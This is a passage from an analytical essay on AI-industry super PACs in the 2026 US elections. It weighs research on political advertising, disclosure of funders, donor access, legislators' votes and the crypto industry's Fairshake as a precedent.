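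Rival money can weaken a threat, as Public First intends, but matching an opponent's budget may not be enough to cancel it. Suppose a second group in the model can attack five members who refuse to back the bill, and each target again loses 4 points. The fifteenth member to back the bill now expects to lose 1.33 points by joining and 0.43 by staying out, because the second group's attacks are spread over 46 people. The difference is less than 1 point, so she joins, but a member who would be only the fourteenth backer would not. Equal money has lowered the threshold from 20 to 15 without removing it, because each member of the smaller side is more likely to be attacked.

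Threats came from both sides in 2026. Gold (2026) reports in Semafor's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC that favors AI regulation, bought $2.5 million in ads against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. A legislator who doubts a safety bill might likewise back it because she fears such groups.

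Support from an unpopular industry can also hurt the candidate who receives it. In October, Guardrails Alliance campaigned against candidates of both parties whom AI money had helped (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). A coalition of more than 50 groups asked politicians to refuse support from Leading the Future (LTF), and the Bleeding the Future campaign says on its website, *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, that it aims at "making LTF toxic." In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race in June after months of criticizing AI super PACs and resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026), though one race can't show that his criticism won him votes.

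The industry's unpopularity probably weakens exchange, access and selection, which depend on helping candidates, more than it weakens threats. A candidate the industry supports may have to defend that support to voters, but an attack ad on another subject still works if viewers don't know or care who paid for it. Bores spent much of his campaign telling voters who was paying for the ads, which would be harder for a legislator with less money and press coverage.

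A threat also depends on whether legislators expect the group to carry it out. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Politico that Leading the Future entered the Bores race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it without scaring politicians much. He has an interest in saying so, but a person familiar with the network's strategy also told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). If legislators believe the network will attack nobody, K is zero and even a lone backer is safe, however much money the network still has. The network could make the threat credible again by attacking another sponsor. It finished the election with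 just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

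## Experiments on voters: advertising and disclosure of who paid

A threat to run attack ads works only if legislators believe the ads would lose them votes. Political scientists have used randomized experiments to test how much ads change votes, and have also compared places that saw more advertising with places that saw less. They mostly found small effects or none in general elections, and larger effects when voters knew little about the candidates. A smaller group of experiments tested whether people react differently to an ad when they learn who paid for it. Few viewers of the 2026 ads knew who had paid for them.

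### What a single ad does

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, the polling firm YouGov recruited a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch one campaign ad, two campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked what they thought of the candidates and how they planned to vote.

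Across 59 experiments, the average ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction the sponsor wanted. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true average could be zero or as high as about 2 points.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that this average hides ads that work very well on some viewers and backfire on others. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. The effect on vote intention did vary between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so an unusually good ad might matter in a close race.

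The results also show that a single experiment can be badly misleading. Only four of the weekly estimates for candidate favorability were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and in three of those the ad seemed to backfire. Someone who read only those four would conclude that political ads usually hurt their sponsors. The largest positive estimate was 0.43 points, according to *Errata*, a list of corrections that leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged.

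These experiments measured the effect of one more ad in a race that already had hundreds of thousands of airings, and participants answered questions right after the ad ended. So the results can't show the effect of a whole advertising campaign.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments in which real campaigns contacted some voters and not others, and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own on personal contact, such as visits from canvassers, and again found an average effect of zero. Contact could still work if a campaign put unusual effort into finding the few persuadable voters, or if it reached people long before the election, but the early effects faded. Few of the 49 experiments tested television, and Kalla and Broockman wrote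 that more evidence on it would be welcome.

Online ads also had a small effect on the vote in a randomized field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), who compared the Democratic vote share in precincts that did and did not receive the ads. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times.

### What an advertising advantage is worth in a House race

Television advertising has a better record in actual election results. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared broadcast advertising with results in more than 4,500 general-election races between 2000 and 2018. They counted ads from candidates, parties and outside groups during the last two months of each campaign.

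Campaigns often advertise where they already expect to do well, which can make ads look more effective than they are. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. People on the two sides of such a border tend to be alike, but they see different numbers of ads because stations sell airtime by market. The researchers also found that future advertising didn't predict current results. If it had, that would have suggested that something other than the ads was responsible.

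The table gives the estimated gain in a candidate's share of the two-party vote from having more ads on the air than the opponent. The lower and higher figures come from the border comparison and a comparison of all counties, and which comparison gives the lower figure varies.

| Office | Gain per 100 extra airings | Gain per 1,000 extra airings |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points | 0.2–0.3 points |
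| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 0.6–0.9 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.8–0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.9–2.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 3.4–3.5 |

Suppose an outside group gives a House candidate an advantage of 1,000 airings. The border estimate is 0.084 points per 100 airings, so

gain = (1,000 / 100) × 0.084 = 0.84 points

Given the standard error, the likely range is about 0.4 to 1.3 points. In a district where 300,000 people vote, an effect of 0.84 points means about 2,500 voters switch from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by about 5,000 votes. That is enough to raise a candidate from 49.5 percent to a winning 50.3 percent, but not to elect one who would otherwise get 45 percent.

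An advantage of 1,000 airings is unusually large. In the variation used in the border comparison, the standard deviation for House races was 175 airings, which corresponds to an effect of about 0.15 points. The estimate assumes that every extra ad has the same effect, and the researchers found signs of diminishing returns only at very high volumes.

This calculation depends only on the difference in airings between the two sides. If the opponent's allies also buy 1,000 airings, the expected gain is zero.

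These numbers suggest that the threat model in the previous section overstates the effect of an attack. It assumed that a legislator would lose 4 points if attacked and would accept an expected loss of 1 point to support an AI safety bill. At the House rate, a 4-point loss would take about 4,800 unanswered airings. If she would lose only 0.84 points, she would back the bill even if she were certain to be attacked, and the threat would deter nobody. A threat to House members must therefore rely mainly on primaries, on districts that are already close, or on legislators who overestimate the effect of ads. Such overestimates may be common, because a legislator who watches attack ads about herself for a month is unlikely to judge their effect from research estimates.

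Advertising cost less per vote in races for offices that voters know less about. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated the cost at about $365 per vote in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor, based on 2016 advertising prices. At $200 a vote, the $5.2 million that the Leading the Future network spent on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina would have won about 26,000 votes, assuming it all paid for television ads and nobody ran ads in response. Television ads may win fewer votes per dollar in House races, because a television market often covers several districts. A group that buys broadcast time in New York City to reach one Manhattan district pays mostly for viewers who can't vote there.

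Ads seem to have a much smaller effect in elections than in survey experiments. In the 2012 presidential race, each airing reached about 3 to 4 percent of the television audience, so 100 airings added about three or four viewings per person. Together, those viewings had an effect of about 0.02 points on Election Day, whereas a single viewing in the surveys had an effect of 0.7 points, though with wide uncertainty. People at home can ignore an ad, and they have days or weeks to forget it. Because the effects fade, outside groups have good reason to advertise late, when reporting deadlines are least likely to reveal their donors before the vote.

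### Why primaries give outside money more scope

Voters in a general election can rely on a candidate's party when they know nothing else about her. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so an ad may supply most of what a voter knows about them. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* reports that Kalla and Broockman's finding of zero persuasive effect applies only to general elections, and that voters in primaries and ballot-measure contests are easier to persuade.

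Surveys show that people know little about candidates for lower offices. In the American National Election Study between 2000 and 2016, 1 percent of respondents couldn't rate the presidential candidates on a scale from cold to warm, while 31 percent couldn't rate the House candidates. In another large survey, nearly half couldn't say how liberal or conservative the House candidates were. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found that advertising did more to inform voters about the candidates in House races than in presidential ones. They found little evidence that ads worked by changing which party's supporters turned out, so ads probably work mainly by changing what people think of the candidates.

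Those surveys concern general elections, where the House candidates include a nominee from each party. Voters probably know even less about a newcomer in a five-way primary. A well-funded group can also supply much of the advertising in such a race. American Mission, for example, paid for nearly half of the ads on Chris Gober's behalf in Texas.

Low turnout in a primary does not increase the effect of television ads on vote share unless the people who vote are easier to persuade. If only 60,000 people vote, a group needs fewer votes to change the result, but its television ads also reach fewer people who will vote. Low turnout helps more with mail and online ads, which a group can aim at people who usually vote in primaries.

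There is little evidence to test the theory about primaries. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw studied only general elections. Coppock and colleagues found that ads in the 2016 presidential primaries moved opinion slightly less than ads in the general election, although the difference could be due to chance. But Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were already among the best-known people in the country, so this result should not reassure a House member facing a primary. No good estimate exists for the kind of race in which the two AI networks spent most of their money.

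Rich groups may also get more out of each ad. Hewitt et al. (2024) studied experiments that campaigns ran for their own use through the testing company Swayable. The company worked with candidates in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups before the 2022 election. The differences between ads were small but meaningful, and the usual theories of persuasion were poor at predicting which ads would do best. A campaign can find its best ad by testing several, but it gains much from this only if it can afford to air that ad widely, which favors a network like Leading the Future. The findings also suggest that a sponsor would choose between immigration, health care and AI by testing ads on all three, and the results could lead it to drop AI even if it had nothing to hide.

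### Does it matter who paid?

A candidate who attacks a rival risks looking nasty, but an outside group can run the attack ad for her. Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov (2012) tested whether this helps in *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* by randomly varying whether an attack ad came from a candidate or from an independent group unknown to viewers. Viewers punished the candidate for running the ad herself but were less inclined to punish her when the group ran it, and on balance the group's ad helped her more.

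Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2015) found much the same in *Attacks without Consequence?*, which reports three experiments with ads that were identical except for the sponsor. Candidates did better when a party made the attack than when they made it themselves, and best when a group did. The most likely explanation was that many viewers didn't connect the candidate with the group's ad.

Naming a group's donors seems to remove much of its advantage over candidates in attack ads. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attacks by unknown groups worked better than attacks by candidates, but only about equally well once viewers learned who the groups' donors were. In an earlier experiment, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky found that people supported the attacked candidate more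 after they saw who had funded the ad. The effect depended partly on how the researchers presented the donor information.

Disclosure therefore removes the extra advantage an attack ad gains from having an unknown sponsor, but the ad can still do as much damage as one from a rival candidate. A voter who learns that technology investors paid for the ad about Alex Bores and immigration enforcement may trust it less but still wonder about his old job.

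Coppock and colleagues found no advantage for ads from outside groups. Ads from PACs and super PACs moved vote intention 1.6 to 2.3 points less than candidates' ads, depending on which other factors the analysis included, and neither difference was statistically significant. But they compared different real ads, so a PAC ad may have been weak for reasons unrelated to its sponsor. The other researchers varied the sponsor, which isolates its effect better. Also, an unknown group's main advantage is that it shields the candidate it helps from a backlash, and this matters less when voters already have firm opinions of her.

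The sponsor experiments carry over to the 2026 ads in one important respect, because viewers learn as little from names like Jobs and Democracy PAC or American Mission as participants did from the names of the unknown groups. But an experiment can make sure that people read a donor's name, whereas a television viewer may miss it. In real campaigns, opponents can also name the donors, as Bores did throughout his race, so voters may hear the information repeatedly but from someone with an obvious motive. And since the experiments question people soon after they see the ad, they do not show whether voters remember the donors on Election Day.

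### Polls about AI money

None of these experiments tested AI donors. No published experiment appears to have shown people the same political ad with and without a statement that AI executives or companies paid for it. The available evidence comes from polls in which people say how they would react to AI money, not from measurements of how they respond to an ad.

A Politico poll in the spring of 2026 came closest to an experiment by asking people to choose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than a rival with a different kind of backer, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026), a copy of Politico's story. Two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to regulate the industry strictly or to set broad principles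 for it. Politico told respondents what each group wanted, which most of the real ads did not do. The poll also left out most of what voters usually know about candidates, including their records, so it probably overstates how many votes a candidate would lose because of the backing.

In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI money looked worse for a candidate than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby whose spending had become a major issue in Democratic primaries. The comparison suggests that the industry has a serious image problem, but it doesn't show how many people would change their vote over AI money.

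Between October 26 and November 3, Hart Research conducted a larger poll about the 2028 presidential race, surveying 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, including South Carolina, Nevada and Michigan. According to *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구*, a Korean news report (박, 2026), 83 percent wanted the party's nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies, 88 percent wanted candidates to promise a comprehensive AI law in their first year in office, and 76 percent wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI alongside the federal government.

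With a sample that large, random error on the 83 percent figure is only a little over 1 point. The bigger problem is that respondents could say yes without giving up a candidate they liked, and they may care far more about health care or prices. Who Decides, a group that favors AI regulation, presented the results to Democratic officials and strategists at an event it organized in San Francisco, and it had an interest in persuading them that the issue wins votes. The poll also covered only Democrats, while half of the Leading the Future network's independent spending supported Republicans.

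Refusing AI money is also harder than the question implies. A candidate can't return an independent expenditure because she never receives the money. She can condemn a super PAC's ads or ask it to stay out of the race, but it may run them anyway.

An experiment could measure what the polls can't. Researchers could take one of the real ads and show it in four versions that name the candidate, the super PAC, the super PAC's donors, or the donors together with their AI companies as its source. Suppose the last version moved vote intention 2 points less than the second. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in an evenly split race, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each version would need roughly

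n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 people

Testing four versions would take about 39,000 people, more than Coppock and colleagues recruited in their whole study. Researchers could reduce that number by asking participants about their politics beforehand, or by measuring opinions of the candidate, which change more easily than votes. A large effect in a small experiment would be suspect, since chance can easily produce one.

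The wording of the label would matter for both networks. "Paid for by AI executives and investors" would describe Leading the Future's money well. A similar label would fit the gifts that Anthropic's staff made to Public First, even though they support the stronger rules that most voters say they want. If voters dislike all AI money, disclosure could hurt candidates on both sides of the safety debate. If they mainly dislike money from people who want weaker rules, as the Politico poll suggests, disclosure would hurt Leading the Future's candidates more. A label that named only the immediate donor would read "Public First Action" for most of Public First's money, which would tell viewers almost nothing.

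## Studies of legislators: access, votes and changes in campaign-finance law

Donors get more meetings with senior congressional officials than other constituents do, but researchers have had much more trouble showing that political money changes votes. Most studies have examined contributions to candidates, which the law caps, rather than the unlimited outside spending that the AI networks rely on. The closest precedent for those networks is the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on the 2024 elections and secured a major law in 2025, although by then it also had the support of a new president.

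### Who gets a meeting

Legislators may meet with donors because of the donations or because they already agree with the donors. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, separated the two explanations with a randomized experiment on 191 House offices. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted more members of one party to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical, emailed the offices to request a 30-minute meeting with about a dozen of its local supporters. All of these supporters had donated to political campaigns, but the email described them as "local campaign donors" to only 64 offices, chosen at random, and as "local constituents" to the other 127.

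| Who agreed to meet the group | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% (3 offices) | 7.8% (5 offices) |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% (3) | 12.5% (8) |
| The member or any senior staffer | 5.5% (7) | 18.8% (12) |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% (55) | 48.4% (31) |

Offices told that attendees were donors were 3.4 times as likely to offer a meeting with the member or a senior staffer. If the word "donors" had no effect, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one in 200 experiments. The word made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, so it mainly changed who attended.

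The ratio of 3.4 is based on a small number of offices. If three of the twelve had sent a junior aide instead, it would have been about 2.6. The experiment also covered only one party, one liberal group and one bill, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a company or a super PAC.

The emails did not claim that the visitors had given to the legislator they wanted to meet. The legislator's office may have hoped for a future gift, wanted to keep the money from going to an opponent, or assumed that donors knew more about policy. The first two motives would apply at least as strongly to the founders of a super PAC, and Kalla and Broockman expected larger effects for wealthy donors. But nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with super PAC donors.

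The experiment also did not show that meetings change policy. Only nine of the legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, with equal proportions in both groups, and the House never voted on it.

### Votes, effort and wording

In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed decades of research on contributions and legislators' votes and found that only one in four studies supported the popular idea that contributions buy votes. In their own analysis, they found little relationship after accounting for lasting differences between legislators and between the places they represent. For example, a senator from a farm state may take farm money and vote for farm subsidies every year, but she would probably vote that way without the money.

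Comparing the votes of legislators who received money with the votes of those who didn't can overstate or understate the money's effect. If a group gives money to ten legislators who already agree with it and nothing to ten opponents, all ten recipients vote its way and none of the others do. The money appears decisive, although it changed no votes. If the group instead gives nothing to ten certain supporters and money to ten doubters, five of whom change their minds because of the gift, half the recipients vote its way, compared with all of the legislators who got nothing. The gifts then appear to have hurt the group's cause, although they won it five votes.

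The one-in-four count is also crude, because it groups studies too small to detect an effect with studies that rule one out. Every study in the review predates super PACs, which can spend far more on a race than a PAC may give a candidate.

Some political scientists looked at legislators' work instead of their votes. In a 1990 study of House committees, Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that members who already agreed with donors tended to put in more effort when they received more money, even where the money made no visible difference to votes. Amy McKay later compared lobbyists' requests with the amendments that senators offered to the bill that became the Affordable Care Act. She found that senators were more likely to offer what a lobbyist wanted if the lobbyist had helped fund their campaigns.

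Neither study assigned the money at random, so lobbyists may have funded the senators who were most likely to help anyway. Amendments are still a sensible place to look for the influence of AI companies, because a legislator can weaken a safety bill by amendment and then vote for it.

### What investors expect a gift to be worth

If politicians reward companies for contributions, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it supported wins. But successful companies tend to support likely winners, so comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the benefit. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch therefore focused on very close elections, where chance largely decides the winner.

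*When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) describes a study of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. On average, a win by a company's candidate raised the company's share price by 0.05 percent, an amount that could easily be due to chance. In *Quid Pro Quo*, their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say they can rule out an effect larger than 0.3 percent.

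The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion, so 0.05 percent of its value is $500,000 and 0.3 percent is $3 million. It gave candidates only $3,750 per election cycle, so one win worth $3 million would repay one cycle's gifts 800 times over. The result shows that gifts to candidates do not matter much to the value of large companies, but the gifts could still be an excellent investment.

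Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used special elections, which fill vacant seats at irregular times, and reached a much larger estimate. Companies that had supported the winner gained between 1.7 and 6.8 percent compared with companies that had supported the loser. Even the low end is more than five times the largest effect that Fowler's team considers plausible. Special elections have the advantage that investors are not reacting to hundreds of other results on the same night. But few of them are close, so a handful of companies having an unusual week could move the average. The estimate from Fowler's team, which uses a larger sample, probably deserves more trust.

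Close elections also leave out some of the legislators a company would most like to influence, such as a tax committee chair who always wins easily. To cover more kinds of races, Fowler and his coauthors checked whether share prices followed candidates' betting odds in 119 Senate contests. They again found no significant relationship.

A more serious problem for the AI case is that this method can detect favors from politicians friendly to a company but not concessions from politicians who fear it. If a company can credibly threaten both candidates, it will get much the same policy whoever wins, so the election result should not move its share price.

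The insurance industry is useful for studying effects on policy rather than share prices, because states regulate insurers closely and the industry is one of the biggest players in state politics. Fouirnaies and Fowler, in *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (2021), examined how measures of the industry's success in each state changed when the state changed its limits on corporate giving. They found little evidence that the ability to give helped insurers. The main weakness of this method is that a state may tighten its rules after a scandal or a change of government that also affects insurance policy. Insurers may also have moved their money to forms of spending that the new rules did not cover.

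### States that lost their bans in 2010

Before *Citizens United*, 23 states banned independent election spending by companies, and 15 of those also banned it by unions. The Supreme Court ended all of these bans at once, regardless of whether a state wanted to keep its own, so researchers can compare the 23 states with the rest. This comparison is more relevant to the AI networks than studies of gifts to candidates, because it concerns outside spending.

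Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016), in *The Business of American Democracy*, found that *Citizens United* raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house race by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. The main threat to this estimate is that 2010 was also a very good year for Republicans nationally. If states that had banned corporate independent spending were already more likely to swing Republican, the estimate would include some of that swing.

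In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) estimated the ruling's effect on state policy, rather than on who won seats, in five areas between 2000 and 2016. They compared each state that lost its ban with a weighted average of unaffected states whose policies had followed the same path before 2010. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the ruling's effect.

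States that lost their bans had a top corporate tax rate about 4 percent lower than comparison states. The gap was about 8 percent in the eight states that had banned spending only by companies. Laws on civil lawsuits also shifted in favor of defendants, who are often companies. Laws on abortion, guns and the government's power to take private property showed no clear change. If the ruling had worked only by electing more conservatives, abortion and gun laws should have changed as well.

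The tax effect is small. Four percent of a 7 percent tax rate is 0.28 percentage points, which would save a company with $10 million in taxable profit about $28,000 a year. Outside spending by companies and unions was also only about a fifth of what state candidates raised. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the amount spent may matter less than officeholders' knowledge that a company could spend more if a bill threatened it. This explanation resembles the threat theory, though they did not test it directly.

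Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling by comparing average changes in the 21 states that lost bans with those in 27 states that had none. They found no significant effect on tax rates, tax breaks for individual companies or tax revenue. They argue that building artificial comparison states leaves too much to the researcher's judgment, and that the true effect is zero rather than the small cut found by Gilens and colleagues.

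Their data do not support a conclusion that strong, because for most tax rates they could rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 percent. A 4 percent cut is too small to rule out, so both teams could be seeing the same small effect, or none. The Roosevelt Institute's *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025), from a think tank that favors reform, presents the state comparisons as evidence of pro-business policy more confidently than the disagreement over taxes justifies.

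Findings about taxes may also apply poorly to AI safety bills. Nearly every company wants a lower tax rate, so thousands of donors push for the same outcome. AI companies disagree about safety rules, and the public pays more attention to AI than to the details of state tax law.

### Big donors and the votes of Congress

Rich individuals, not companies, supplied most of the new campaign money after the 2010 Citizens United ruling, much as Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans did for Leading the Future. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, calculate that the top 1 percent of donors gave 7.4 percent of federal campaign money before the ruling and 22.7 percent by 2018.

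The researchers matched people's survey answers about particular bills with their own legislators' votes on those bills. After 2010, legislators agreed with people in the top three income groups 2.1 percentage points more often and with people in the bottom three 4.2 points less often. The combined shift of 6.3 points is fairly large, since legislators agreed with the average group only about 54 percent of the time. The shift appeared in both parties and was strongest on taxes and spending.

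Comparing years before and after 2010 is an imperfect test because Congress had different members and voted on different bills. Babenko and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift was larger among legislators who relied more on the biggest donors. They then used the deaths of major donors, which cause legislators to lose money for reasons unrelated to their votes. Legislators with more money from big donors still moved further toward the views of the wealthy.

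This is some of the best evidence that large donors affect votes, but it depends on the assumption that donors influence legislators only through their money. If a donor was also a friend or adviser, her death would end that influence too. The study also measures legislators' agreement with rich people in general, so it can't show whether a few donors could change a vote on a subject like testing AI models, on which most rich people have no strong view.

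### Crypto, the closest precedent

Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, was the model for Leading the Future. Estimates of the crypto industry's spending on the 2024 elections are $130 million (White, *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, 2026) and $134 million (Noosphere, *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs*, 2026). Andreessen Horowitz contributed about $47 million to crypto PACs in that cycle.

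Fairshake and its two affiliates spent money in 65 congressional races, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller 2025). They spent the most, $40.1 million, to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The affiliates also spent about $20 million on Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, the Democrats who won Senate seats in Arizona and Michigan.

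Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost in March 2024. Porter favored strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group that wants tighter rules, reports in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* that most of the crypto PACs' spending paid for messages unrelated to crypto. A legislator who followed the race could conclude that the industry might attack her on any subject, even before she had voted on anything.

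On July 18, 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which sets rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. In the House, 102 Democrats had voted for it. About 78 House Democrats, many of whom had also backed the GENIUS Act, voted for the CLARITY Act, a broader bill defining how the government regulates digital assets. The CLARITY Act then stalled in the Senate until the Banking Committee approved it in May 2026.

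### Did the money pass the law?

The change of president explains much of the crypto industry's success in Congress in 2025. Biden and his chief securities regulator, Gary Gensler, were skeptical of crypto, and in 2024 Biden vetoed a bill on how firms hold customers' crypto (Fortune, *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*, 2024). Trump supported the industry, and his family had crypto businesses. With Republicans also controlling both chambers, the industry would probably have won some kind of law that year without Fairshake, though it had given money to Trump too.

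The Senate seats that Fairshake helped to win did not decide whether the GENIUS Act passed. The Senate approved it by 68 votes to 30, and such bills usually need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin had all voted no, it would still have had 65. Brown would have lost his committee chair even if he had kept his seat, because Republicans won the majority. Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill* notes that Moreno cosponsored the bill, but there were plenty of other Republican sponsors.

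In *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, Diehl accuses the Democrats who voted yes of deciding that "the industry money was worth it." His list starts with FIT21, a 2024 bill that would have moved oversight of most crypto assets to a smaller regulator. FIT21 was similar to the CLARITY Act, so the two votes can be compared. In May 2024, before most of Fairshake's spending, 71 House Democrats voted for FIT21, about 35 percent of those voting. In July 2025, 78 voted for CLARITY, about 37 percent. On this measure, the most expensive part of the industry's campaign changed Democratic support very little.

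That comparison has two limitations. Trump's family businesses gave Democrats a new reason to vote against crypto bills in 2025, so steady support could hide some movement toward the industry. The 2024 vote is also a poor baseline, because Fairshake already had its fortune and had beaten Porter two months earlier. If fear of Fairshake changed votes, it may have done so by then.

AIPAC's spending may also have contributed to Fairshake's reputation. Mueller found that AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees had spent money in 61 of the 65 races that Fairshake's network entered. AIPAC's super PAC began spending against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York a month before Fairshake did, and spent $9.9 million to Fairshake's $2.1 million. Insiders told Mueller that Fairshake had followed AIPAC into races it expected to win, which Fairshake denies. Some overlap was inevitable because AIPAC endorsed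 361 candidates. If each was in a different race, about 50 of 65 randomly chosen races would have included one. But a group that joins races others are already winning can look more powerful than it is, and one crypto advocate told Mueller that the aim was to build a "mystique."

Banks mostly did not fight the GENIUS Act. *Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was in large part because the bill appeared to stop stablecoins from paying interest that would have let them compete with bank accounts.

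### An estimate of the effect on votes

Ferguson and colleagues also estimated how crypto money related to House Democrats' votes. They left out Republicans because nearly all of them supported the bills. For the same reason, White's example of two Florida Republicans, who voted for both bills after crypto super PACs helped them win special elections in 2025, is weak evidence about the money's effect.

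Each additional $1,000 that a Democrat received from crypto interests raised the odds of a yes vote on the GENIUS Act by 0.2 percent. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a legislator with a 45 percent chance of voting yes has odds of 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. To find the effect of a larger sum, multiply by 1.002 once for every $1,000:

new odds = 0.82 × 1.002^(dollars / 1,000)

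| Additional crypto money | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1.00 | 45% |
| $10,000 | 1.02 | 45.5% |
| $100,000 | 1.22 | 50% |
| $500,000 | 2.72 | 69% |

An additional $100,000 would raise a 45 percent chance of voting yes to about 50 percent. About half of House Democrats voted yes, so that much money could matter to many undecided members. For comparison, each extra percentage point of households earning over $200,000 in a district raised the odds by 7.4 percent, so three more points would shift a representative about as much as the $100,000.

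The main threat to this estimate, as in the older studies of votes, is that crypto donors had good reason to fund Democrats who already liked crypto. Ferguson and colleagues accounted for ideology, and more conservative Democrats were more likely to vote yes, but general ideology is a poor measure of someone's opinion of stablecoins. The researchers are also open critics of the industry, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the analysis, though their criticism is no reason to reject the results.

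Their earlier study of financial regulation has a better design. It followed Democrats who had voted for the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened rules on banks, and asked which of them later voted to weaken it. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with a 13.9 percent increase in the odds of switching. Because everyone in the sample had first voted for the act, a general liking for banks is a less likely explanation. Some legislators may still have changed their minds first and received the money afterward.

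If threats work, estimates of this kind will probably be too low. A Democrat who voted yes because she feared being targeted as Porter was may have received no money, and her vote would then count as evidence that legislators support crypto without being given any. Mike Rogers, the Republican whom Slotkin defeated in Michigan, changed his position without receiving money, and Fairshake spent more than $10 million supporting Slotkin. According to White, Rogers said in 2017 that he was no fan of Bitcoin but presented himself as a supporter by 2024. White suspects that he hoped for the industry's help, though he may have just followed his party.

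Some of the most direct evidence comes from what politicians and the industry expected of each other. In May 2026, Fairshake had $165 million but had not yet announced which races it would enter. Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported that Republicans who had advanced the industry's bills were furious, which suggests that they expected election support in return. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase started, planned to grade members of Congress mainly on their GENIUS and CLARITY votes. Josh Vlasto, who speaks for both Fairshake and Leading the Future, called the legislation "the most important vote members will take this Congress." None of this proves a bargain, but members knew that the industry was tracking their votes and had the money to act on them.

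The AI networks have a harder task than Fairshake did. The crypto industry faced no rival network with tens of millions of dollars, and it was mainly asking Congress for favorable rules. Leading the Future has to stop rules that most voters want, and it faces a well-funded opponent.

### Bills that nobody introduces

The studies of votes all cover only bills that reached a vote, so they miss legislators who drop an idea after watching what happened to someone else. Those decisions often leave no public document.

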